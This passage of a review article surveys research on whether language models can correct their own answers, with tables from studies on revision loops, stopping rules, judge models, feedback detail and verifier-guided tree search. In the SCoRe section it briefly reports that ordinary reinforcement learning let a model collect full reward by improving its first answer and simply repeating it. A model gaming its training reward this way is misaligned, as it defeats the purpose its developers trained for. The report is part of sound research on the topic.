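| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

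Self-correction raised accuracy in every case when labels were used, but without labels accuracy never rose above that of the first answer. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also got worse with each of the three review prompts Huang and colleagues used.

Besides protecting right answers, labels help a model eliminate wrong ones. A CommonSenseQA question has five options, so a model told that its first choice is wrong has four left. Two rounds of random guessing among the untried options would find the right answer half the time, which would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. Most of its gain on this dataset could therefore have come from elimination.

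GPT-4's results on GSM8K illustrate how hard it is for a strong model to repair as many answers as it breaks. Reitich points out that 191 of its 200 first answers were right, and 183 were right after one round of correction without labels. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 must have broken between 8 and 17 right ones. Even if it broke only eight, it would have had to repair eight of the nine wrong answers to make up for them. With labels, it could not break any right answers, and it repaired four wrong ones.

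Huang and colleagues also argued that a method should beat other uses of the same number of model responses. They compared debate, in which several copies of a model criticize each other's answers, with self-consistency, which samples independent answers and returns the most common one. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while self-consistency scored 85.3% and 88.2%. This comparison did not directly test a model revising its own answer, which had already done worse than a single response.

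A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. On a writing task from the Self-Refine paper, the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and the revisions scored 75.1.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and similarly found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves through prompting alone, except on a few unusually suitable tasks. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback or after training on large amounts of data.

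### Newer models give mixed results

Later results are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their answers once without outside feedback. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests causal reasoning.

The two-state model helps explain the difference. The last column of this table applies its formula to four of Zhang's results.

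| Model and questions | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Settled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 19.1% | 35.0% | 17.4% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 4.2% | 48.1% | 79.5% | 86.0% | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 1.4% | 20.7% | 85.8% | 87.6% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 5.4% | 35.0% | 89.3% | 88.2% | 87% |

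Llama-3.1-8B changed correct answers to wrong ones most often, but it gained the most accuracy because so few of its first answers were correct. Its first score is far below what it usually achieves on GSM8K, so many of its first answers may have been cut off or badly formatted. Llama-3.1-70B fixed wrong answers just as often and changed far fewer correct ones to wrong, but it lost accuracy because it started above the level at which its accuracy settles under repeated correction.

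The errors a strong model still makes may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked three older models to fix only the school maths problems they had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, which had solved 94% of the problems, fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5, which had solved 66%, fixed 45 of 168 (27%). DeepSeek-Chat made too few errors to establish a difference. Recognizing an error and fixing it were also separate abilities. Claude 3 Haiku labeled only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong but fixed 29% when told to check its work.

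### Self-verification over repeated rounds

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop that continues only when the model judges its own answer to be wrong. The model then identifies the first faulty step, and the program has the model continue from just before that step. The study tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of maths, science and common-sense questions.

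Iterative correction improved accuracy by 20–40% when an oracle decided which answers needed revision. When the models judged their own answers, most models' verdicts were right 60–80% of the time, with an average false reject rate of 33% and a false accept rate of 32%. Revision made 10.9% of the initially correct answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. At those rates, it raises accuracy only if fewer than 36% of a model's first answers are right.

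Over repeated rounds, the models flagged a growing share of wrong answers but recognized fewer and fewer of the right ones. Selection probably contributes, because right answers that are easy to recognize pass early and leave the loop, while those the model misjudges stay and go through more revisions.

Having each model judge an answer several times did not solve the problem. Samanta and colleagues collected nine verdicts per answer and had the model revise the answer only if all nine were negative. This cut the false reject rate to 5%, but the loop missed 65% of the wrong answers. It made 6.0% of the right answers wrong and corrected 3.5% of the wrong ones, almost the same ratio as with a single verdict.

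Samanta and colleagues got a better result by returning the model's first answer unless the loop ended with the model accepting an answer. Accepted answers showed a net gain. When the loop ended because the model called an answer wrong but couldn't find the faulty step, it had turned 51% of the initially correct answers wrong. When the loop ran out of rounds, the figure was 77%. Returning the first answer in both of these cases made the overall effect positive.

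### When should a loop stop?

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a more general stopping rule. Let *b* be the probability that the current answer is right, α the chance that revision repairs a wrong answer, and β the chance that it breaks a right one. Another round is worthwhile only if the expected repairs exceed the expected damage:

(1 − *b*)·α > *b*·β, or equivalently *b* < α / (α + β)

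In the earlier example, α is 10% and β is 40%, so the loop should revise only answers with less than a 20% chance of being right. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time and a 90% accurate verifier rejects one of its answers. That answer still has a 31% chance of being right, so the loop should keep it. A second, independent rejection would lower that chance to 5%, so the loop should then revise the answer.

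Wu and colleagues estimate *b* from eight verdicts per round, and α and β from up to 300 answers with known labels before and after revision. They tested the stopping rule in a deliberately harsh setting, where mismatched prompts made Qwen2.5-3B change many right answers to GSM8K problems into wrong ones. Five forced revisions reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. With the stopping rule, accuracy was 72.2%, which was not significantly better than making no revisions. In a more favorable setting, five revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the rule stopped too early and reached only 84.5%.

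An accurate verifier helps only if the loop acts on its verdicts. In another harsh test on GSM8K, Wu and colleagues used a process reward model whose false accept and false reject rates totaled only about 20%. But the loop required five revisions regardless of the verdicts, and accuracy fell from 72.7% to 9.7%.

The stopping rule also fails when the verifier can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. With Llama-3-8B, it reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 22.3% because the estimates of the verifier's error rates were badly wrong. A cruder rule, which kept the old answer unless the new one received at least five more of the eight votes, reached 79.3%, close to the result without revision.

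Zhang tried to predict from the first answer alone whether a revision would help, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers predicted to benefit raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision left it at 56.1%. These results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm for every test that the predictor was fitted and evaluated on separate data.

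### Revising one answer or sampling many

Even a loop that improves on its first answer may be a poor use of computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls, so the fair comparison is with a vote among seven independent answers. With the same number of tokens, Self-Refine did worse than repeated sampling on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Reflexion, a related method in which the model keeps written notes on its failed attempts, also did worse.

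The same pattern appears in reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought before they answer. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that voting among independent answers beat answering repeatedly in sequence on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition. When the model answered in sequence, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking it to find and fix problems.

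One reason is that revision often produces nothing new. In the system described in *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), 49% of first revisions reproduced the previous solution word for word. When this happened, the system kept the answer as a vote and used the remaining computation for a fresh sample. At equal computation, it matched majority voting on three of five competition-maths benchmarks and trailed it by up to 7.3 points on the other two. Each revision used computation that could have gone to another vote. On one benchmark, though, the system was faster, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per question compared with 176.5 for voting.

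*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati et al., 2026) describes a broader form of this problem. It defines an attractor as a group of similar answers that a method rarely leaves after entering. Across 27 combinations of methods, models and benchmarks, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor by their fourth answer. Some attractors contained only wrong answers, even though another run on the same question found a right one. On such questions the repair rate is close to zero, so further rounds achieve little.

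Switching at random between three models helped runs escape wrong answers and raised coverage 3.3 points above that of independent sampling with the same number of attempts. But the runs also abandoned right answers more easily, and simple mixtures did not improve the accuracy of the final answer. A schedule that balanced mixing with use of the strongest model alone improved it by about two points.

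### Training models to correct themselves

The strongest evidence in favor of self-correction comes from models trained for it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduces a method called SCoRe. The model answers a problem, is told that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model must judge for itself whether that answer was correct.

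They first tried fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections. The models learned to leave their answers almost unchanged, and one version neither repaired nor broke a single answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, because a model can earn the full reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it. SCoRe works against this in two stages:

1. Reward only the second answer, while keeping the first close to what the original model would write.
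2. Reward both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

On 500 competition maths problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it was asked to correct itself. After SCoRe training, self-correction raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. With training, the share of all problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

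With these figures, the settled accuracy in the two-state model rises from 24% to 86%. Lower breakage alone would have raised it to 81%, and better repair alone to 33%, so the training helped mainly by teaching the model to leave right answers alone. These long-run figures are useful only for comparing the two effects, because Kumar and colleagues trained a single round of correction and warn that later rounds may work less well.

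SCoRe also beat sampling alone at an equal budget of 32 solutions per problem. Voting among 32 independent answers improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 answers, correcting each once and then voting improved it by 10.5 points. Trained correction can therefore be worth the compute even without an outside verifier.

Later methods train the verdict more directly. *S²R* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models both to check and to correct their answers. The trained models fixed more wrong answers and changed fewer right ones. In *PAG* (2025), the model writes a new answer only if it judges the previous one wrong. This keeps it from repeating its first answer with superficial changes and makes SCoRe's two stages unnecessary.

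### Correction inside reasoning models

Reasoning models often seem to correct themselves within a single response by writing a solution, then questioning and rechecking it. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight such models on five maths benchmarks and found that these checks rarely changed the answer. Training on examples with more reflection improved accuracy, but mainly by making the first answer better.

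Other studies also found that these checks correct few errors. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all formatting errors. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) forced models to reconsider wrong answers, and most models corrected them less than 5% of the time. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better but stayed below 10%. *FoE* (2026) found that when a response contains several solutions, the first tends to be the best, and reflection becomes rarer and shallower in the later ones.

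Such models seldom change a right answer or correct a wrong one. More specific prompts may help them correct wrong answers. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* retested 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ, another reasoning model, had failed to correct a wrong answer. The models corrected some of these answers when prompted to explain the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change their strategy.

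A reasoning model may also notice and fix a mistake before it finishes its first solution. A study that compares the first candidate answer with the last would count this as a better first answer rather than as a correction.

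## Does the content of feedback help beyond the verdict?

An iterative correction loop needs the verifier's verdict to decide whether to continue, but many verifiers also return information about what went wrong. Feedback on the singer query that used `age >= 20` instead of `age > 20` could have four levels of detail:

- *verdict*: the query is wrong.
- *location*: the error is in the WHERE clause.
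- *explanation*: "above age 20" excludes singers aged exactly 20.
- *proposed repair*: replace `>=` with `>`.

More detailed feedback should make a repair more likely. But each round of feedback also gives the generator another attempt, which raises accuracy by itself.

An experiment should therefore compare revisions with an equal number of fresh answers. To show that the details of the feedback helped, it must also compare revisions made with detailed feedback to the same number made with only the verdict.

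### Verdicts and critiques in early experiments

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, made both comparisons with GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four kinds of puzzle. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it must give connected points different colors. In Blocksworld, it must find a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with its terms disguised.

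GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and each new prompt contained all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. Either GPT-4 itself or an error-free program judged the answers. Depending on the test, the program gave only a verdict, described the first error, or listed every error. In a further test, GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, with no feedback, until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

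| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 as judge | Verdict only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh answers | 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Describing the errors to the model made almost no difference on three of the four puzzles. Fresh answers did about as well as revisions and used fewer tokens, because the prompt did not grow after each failure. Most of the improvement came from having more attempts and a program that could identify a correct one.

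GPT-4 was a poor replacement for that program. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colorings, and its critiques often mentioned connections that did not exist.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback often doesn't matter, but Blocksworld is an exception. Describing the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% from 15 fresh answers. A gap that large on 100 problems is unlikely to be due to chance. The same kind of feedback did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, where an error message might read that the "succumb" action requires "pain" to be true. GPT-4 could evidently use an error message about stacking blocks but not an equivalent one in disguised terms.

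A more recent experiment also found that the verdict accounts for most of the benefit. *GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to generate graphs that satisfied stated constraints and used a program to check each constraint. A bare pass or fail produced 75% of the gain, and more detailed feedback produced the rest. Neither more rounds nor more detail helped with constraints that required domain knowledge, such as what real networks in a field look like. The verifier could detect these failures, but the generator lacked the knowledge to fix them.

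### Locating the error

Telling a model where its reasoning went wrong lets it keep the part that was right. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested this on step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, with the first mistake in each marked. Their method gives the model no explanation:

1. Delete the mistaken step and everything after it.
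2. Sample a different step in its place, with up to eight tries.
3. Let the model continue from there to a new answer.

For comparison, they also restarted solutions from randomly chosen steps. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers each version repaired and the percentage of right answers it broke. A right answer could be broken because some solutions reached it despite a mistake along the way.

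| Task | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location | Broken, true location | Broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Restarting from the true location of the mistake repaired 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as restarting from a random location. The random restarts control for most of the benefit of another attempt, but they are a weak substitute for a fresh answer, because a restart after the mistake keeps the mistake, and sometimes the random choice was "no mistake", so there was no new attempt. The figures for right answers that became wrong are also rough, because four of the five tasks had only 45 solutions with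 right answers.

As the two-state model implies, even the true location of an error can lower accuracy if most answers are already right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on shuffled objects, their method would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

In tests with simulated mistake locators of varying accuracy, the gains from correcting wrong answers exceeded the losses from spoiling right ones on most tasks once the locator was right about 60–70% of the time. No model tested was that accurate overall. The best, GPT-4, found the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none in 53% of cases. A small classifier, tested on each of five tasks after training on the others, beat simple prompting of PaLM 2 on four of them, but its best score was 38%.

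### Explanations from stronger models and from people

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, studied explanations of faulty programs. A model wrote a program. If the program failed its unit tests, a model received the error message, explained the fault in words and wrote a repair. The researchers compared this with drawing the same total number of fresh programs and testing each one.

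At equal budgets, repair often improved little or not at all on fresh sampling. On APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as fresh sampling when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, but 0.97 times as well when it wrote two and repaired each ten times. Starting with more programs made it more likely that at least one was close enough to correct for a repair to work.

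Better explanations made repair more useful. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained a weaker model's errors, the weaker model's repairs beat both self-repair and fresh sampling at every budget. However, the weaker model wrote all the fresh programs, so this does not show whether the stronger model would have helped more by writing the programs itself.

Olausson and colleagues also asked 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 failed programs written by GPT-4. For each program, GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each of four explanations, two by humans and two of its own. Its repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with human explanations and 33.3% with its own. On competition-level problems, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. The number of repairs was the same, so the difference came from the content of the explanations.

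Only 2 of the 80 human explanations gave GPT-4 the finished code. The human explanations differed from GPT-4's own mainly in being more accurate. Seven were obviously wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. GPT-4 was more likely than the human participants to propose a specific small change, so a more explicit repair was no advantage if the diagnosis was wrong.

### Critiques in the JETTS benchmark

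By 2025, developers had trained specialized judge models that could compare answers, rate them and write critiques. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the JETTS benchmark to measure whether such judges improve a generator's answers. It covers ten judges (7 to 70 billion parameters) and eight generators (6.7 to 72 billion) on eight datasets of maths, programming and instruction following.

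In the re-ranking test, the judge chooses among ten answers, made up of the greedy one and nine random samples. In the beam search test, which covers only maths and code, the judge keeps the best five of ten partial answers, and the generator extends each of those in two ways. In the revision test, the generator starts from its greedy answer and revises it up to nine times using the judge's rating and critique. The judge then chooses among all the versions, again at most ten.

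For re-ranking and beam search, JETTS measures a judge's *helpfulness*:

helpfulness = (accuracy with the judge − greedy accuracy) / (accuracy with an oracle − greedy accuracy)

If greedy answers are 60% accurate, the judge reaches 65%, and an oracle would reach 80%, helpfulness is the judge's 5-point gain divided by the oracle's 20-point gain, or 0.25. A score of 1 matches the oracle, 0 means no improvement over greedy generation, and a negative score means the judge lowered accuracy. Dividing by the oracle's gain puts easy and hard datasets on the same scale.

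An oracle cannot set an upper limit for revision, because the judge's critiques change which answers the generator writes. JETTS instead divides revision's accuracy by re-ranking's, and separately by greedy generation's, and uses the smaller ratio as the score, so revision scores above 1 only if it beats both. If revision reaches 63%, re-ranking 65% and greedy generation 60%, the ratios are 0.97 and 1.05, and the score is 0.97.

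| Judge | Re-ranking | Beam search | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 0.072 | – |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.943 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 0.015 | – |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | −0.083 | 0.966 |
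| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

Re-ranking with the largest judges achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. Judges helped most with instruction following and mostly made results worse on code. No judge reliably beat majority voting on the two maths datasets where Zhou and colleagues could use it. In beam search, a process reward model with only 7 billion parameters outperformed every judge.

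None of the six judges that could write critiques scored above 1 for revision. Revision never clearly beat both greedy generation and re-ranking on any dataset. Averaging the smaller of two noisy ratios lowers the scores somewhat, so a score of 0.98 doesn't prove that revision did harm, but the results contain no sign of a benefit either.

The scores near 1 are also less impressive than they look. Themis has the highest revision score but the lowest re-ranking score of the ten judges. When a judge re-ranks badly, revision mainly has to match greedy generation, and a loop that hardly changes the greedy answer will roughly do that. Most generators made few revisions, and even for Llama 3.1 8B, which revised the most, the judge's most frequent final choice was the original answer. The revised versions also had lower coverage than ten independent samples.

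Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions to find out why the critiques helped so little. The judges gave high ratings to wrong answers that were easy to follow, so the generator got no feedback about the mistake. The judges also criticized minor style issues in correct answers, which led to pointless rewriting that sometimes made the answer wrong.

JETTS allows revision and re-ranking the same maximum number of answers, but revision often uses fewer. It also tests each judge's verdicts and critiques together, so it can't establish whether the same critiques would have helped if the verdicts had been correct. Its judges and generators are mostly small models from 2024.

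### Solver feedback for logic programs

Compilers, proof checkers and logic solvers report errors precisely, so their feedback doesn't depend on a judge's taste in style. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had a language model translate each problem into an answer set program, which states the problem's rules. A solver then looked for solutions that satisfy those rules, and the model read the solver's output and either accepted the result or rewrote the program.

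Across five models and six benchmarks, average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them. The models made 2.18 revisions per problem on average. This comparison doesn't control for extra attempts, since it compares one program with several.

The kinds of error that disappeared suggest how the feedback helped. The table shows how many wrong final programs four reasoning models wrote for two sets of logic grid puzzles and a set of unusual sudokus.

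| Error | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't compile | 360 | 18 |
| Solver runs out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Program has no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Program gives a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |
| Total | 610 | 258 |

Nearly all of the net improvement came from programs that had not compiled. A compiler gives a location and an explanation for compilation errors. Programs with no solution hardly became less common, and for these the solver reports only that there is no solution. Wrong solutions became slightly more common, probably because some programs had deeper mistakes that appeared only once they compiled.

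A system could also discard programs that don't compile and write new ones, as Chen and colleagues' error check did in re-ranking. Ishay and Lee's figures allow a rough comparison with revision. On the first set of grid puzzles, 39% of o4-mini's first programs were right, and the revision loop wrote an average of 1.9 programs per puzzle. Suppose a system instead wrote 190 separate programs for 100 puzzles, stopping on each puzzle once it was solved. The extra programs would all go to puzzles that the first program had failed, so on average at most 39% of the 190 would be right. That would solve at most about 74 of the 100 puzzles, whereas the revision loop solved 95%.

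The same calculation for o4-mini on Mystery Blocksworld gives a limit of 55%, but the loop solved 72.7%. In these cases, revision seems to have achieved more than extra attempts alone could, even with a perfect verifier. For most other combinations of model and benchmark, the limit is too high to tell whether it did.

The solver could not check whether a program represented the problem correctly, so the language model still gave the final verdict. Of the results each model accepted, 5% were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek V3. On one set of reasoning problems, revisions reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 97.5% to 93.8%.

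### Training a verifier to explain errors

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a verifier specifically to write useful feedback. A model that cannot find the flaw in a solution by itself may find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. Their method turns this into training data:

1. Show one copy of the model a problem, an attempted solution and the correct solution, and have it judge the attempt and explain any errors.
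2. Show another copy only the problem and the attempt, and train it to give the same feedback as the first copy.
3. Also reward the second copy for correct verdicts.

After training, the verifier no longer needs the correct solutions. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the first step, because the models it tested struggled to locate mistakes even when given the correct solution. But the method only requires the first copy to be more reliable than the second.

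Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as the generator. They used maths problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time and allowed 20 rounds of revision. Accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B as the verifier and 27.4% with the trained verifier. On science questions of similar difficulty, accuracy was 11.5% without verification, 11.4% with the untrained verifier and 42.4% with the trained one. Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts helped little in maths.

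These gains come from both better verdicts and better explanations. To separate the two, Wu and Raghunathan gave the generator correct verdicts and varied only the accompanying message. The baseline was a stock sentence, "Your solution appears to be incorrect." Replacing it with the untrained verifier's feedback raised final accuracy on the maths problems by 5.2 points, and using the trained verifier's feedback instead added another 3.2. The verdicts and the maximum number of rounds were the same throughout, so the 8.4-point difference came from the content of the feedback. This is the cleanest evidence so far that a language model's explanations can help beyond the verdict.

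Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with re-ranking, counting each revision as one additional sample. Revision won when the generator was the original Qwen3-8B, with both the trained and the untrained verifier. It lost when the generator was a version of Qwen3-8B trained further with reinforcement learning to get its first answer right. They attribute this loss to the generator never having learned to use feedback. When they continued its training with the verifier's feedback in the loop, revision beat re-ranking again.

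### Acting on correct feedback

The generator's ability to use feedback can limit a self-correction loop as much as the verifier's ability to give it. Kamoi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that generating the feedback was the bottleneck. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models also fail to make full use of good feedback. The paper could not explain this by the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data or the complexity of the reasoning, and changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly.

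In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested feedback that contained no errors. They asked 19 models to write texts that met exact requirements, such as a given word count or particular words in particular places. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation. If a text was too long, the feedback gave the exact number of words to delete, which comes close to a proposed repair. Each model had up to eight revisions.

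Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The strongest models of 2026 therefore rarely fail at this kind of correction. However, some of their successes were first drafts that needed no feedback, and Jiang and colleagues did not compare the detailed reports with bare verdicts or fresh attempts.

One experiment started the weaker models from the same drafts, to test whether differences in their first drafts explained the gaps between them. Llama 3.1 8B then reached the exact word count in 84.6% of cases, and the larger Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. Another Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged when told to add up to 20 words or delete up to 10. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft exactly, and runs that repeated a draft were much less likely to succeed later.

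Extra detail in feedback can also do harm when the answer is already good. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) tested seven models on revising translations in six language directions. Feedback with more supporting detail damaged the translations more.

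## Do trained verifiers make tree search worthwhile?

Tree search needs reliable scores for unfinished answers, though it doesn't need explanations of what is wrong with them. Chen and colleagues had to complete each partial query before a language model could judge it. Other researchers have trained verifiers to score partial answers directly. These verifiers are either process reward models or value models, which estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer. Tree search with such verifiers has sometimes beaten re-ranking at equal computation, usually by a few percentage points, but a test on 23 benchmarks found no significant gain.

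### A test on 23 mathematics benchmarks

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used problems ranging from school exercises to the AIME competition. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the verifier was the matching process reward model, also with 7 billion parameters. Re-ranking sampled eight solutions and returned the one with the highest score at its last step. The researchers compared it with four kinds of search:

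- *Greedy search* samples several possible next steps and keeps the one with the highest score.
- *Beam search* kept four partial solutions and sampled six next steps for each.
- *Greedy best-first search* always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree.
- *Monte Carlo tree search* completes partial solutions and chooses branches by the average score of the finished ones.

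| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking, 8 solutions | 72.7 | 82 |
| Majority vote, 8 solutions | 71.4 | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from re-ranking in accuracy, although beam search generated 2.6 times as many tokens and Monte Carlo tree search 11 times as many. Greedy search with six candidates used less compute than re-ranking but was slightly less accurate.

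Greedy best-first search failed because it finished a solution only 53% of the time, compared with at least 96% for the other methods. It probably kept returning to short partial solutions whenever a new step lowered the score of a longer one. A version that favored longer partial solutions reached only 48.1%.

Monte Carlo tree search averaged lower than re-ranking because of one benchmark, MMLU-STEM, where it scored 31.7% and re-ranking scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, the averages would be 73.0% for Monte Carlo tree search and 72.6% for re-ranking. Monte Carlo tree search also solved three more problems than re-ranking on each of two 30-problem AIME sets. It may therefore help slightly on hard problems, but it uses a very large amount of compute.

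The verifier's scores were less informative earlier in a solution, where a search needs them most. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because even a perfect verifier can't predict the outcome of a partial solution that the generator will complete correctly half the time. The verifier was trained on problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, and the correlation was also weaker on other benchmarks.

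Cinquin and colleagues also tested whether the searches had sampled too few steps. They designed a rule that keeps sampling next steps for as long as the expected improvement in score exceeds a set cost. If *m* is the best score so far, *f* the score of the next sample and *c* the cost, the search continues while

E[max(0, *f* − *m*)] > *c*

Suppose the best score is 0.80, and another sample has a 20% chance of scoring 0.95 and otherwise scores no higher than 0.80. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for drawing another sample, so the search stops and takes the best step it has. Two versions of this rule scored 70.5% and 71.4%, both significantly below re-ranking, although searching harder for high-scoring steps should have found more right answers if the scores were accurate. Increasing the number of candidates in greedy search from 6 to 20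 didn't help either.

The verifier also limited re-ranking. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 79.8% of problems, seven percentage points above re-ranking's accuracy. These results all come from one generator and one verifier, but Cinquin and colleagues expect the same outcome with other process reward models that have similar weaknesses.

### Discarding every viable path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied how beam search changes as it grows and compared it with repeated sampling, which draws independent answers. They trained generators from two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and guided the search with either a value model or a process reward model.

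They measured coverage, so their baseline, unlike re-ranking, never had to pick an answer. This matters because coverage was seven points higher than the accuracy of re-ranking in the experiment by Cinquin and colleagues.

The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points. The problems come from MATH, which has five difficulty levels, and the generator was DeepSeekMath.

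| Difficulty | Value model, 1 answer | Value model, 32 answers | Process reward model, 1 answer | Process reward model, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
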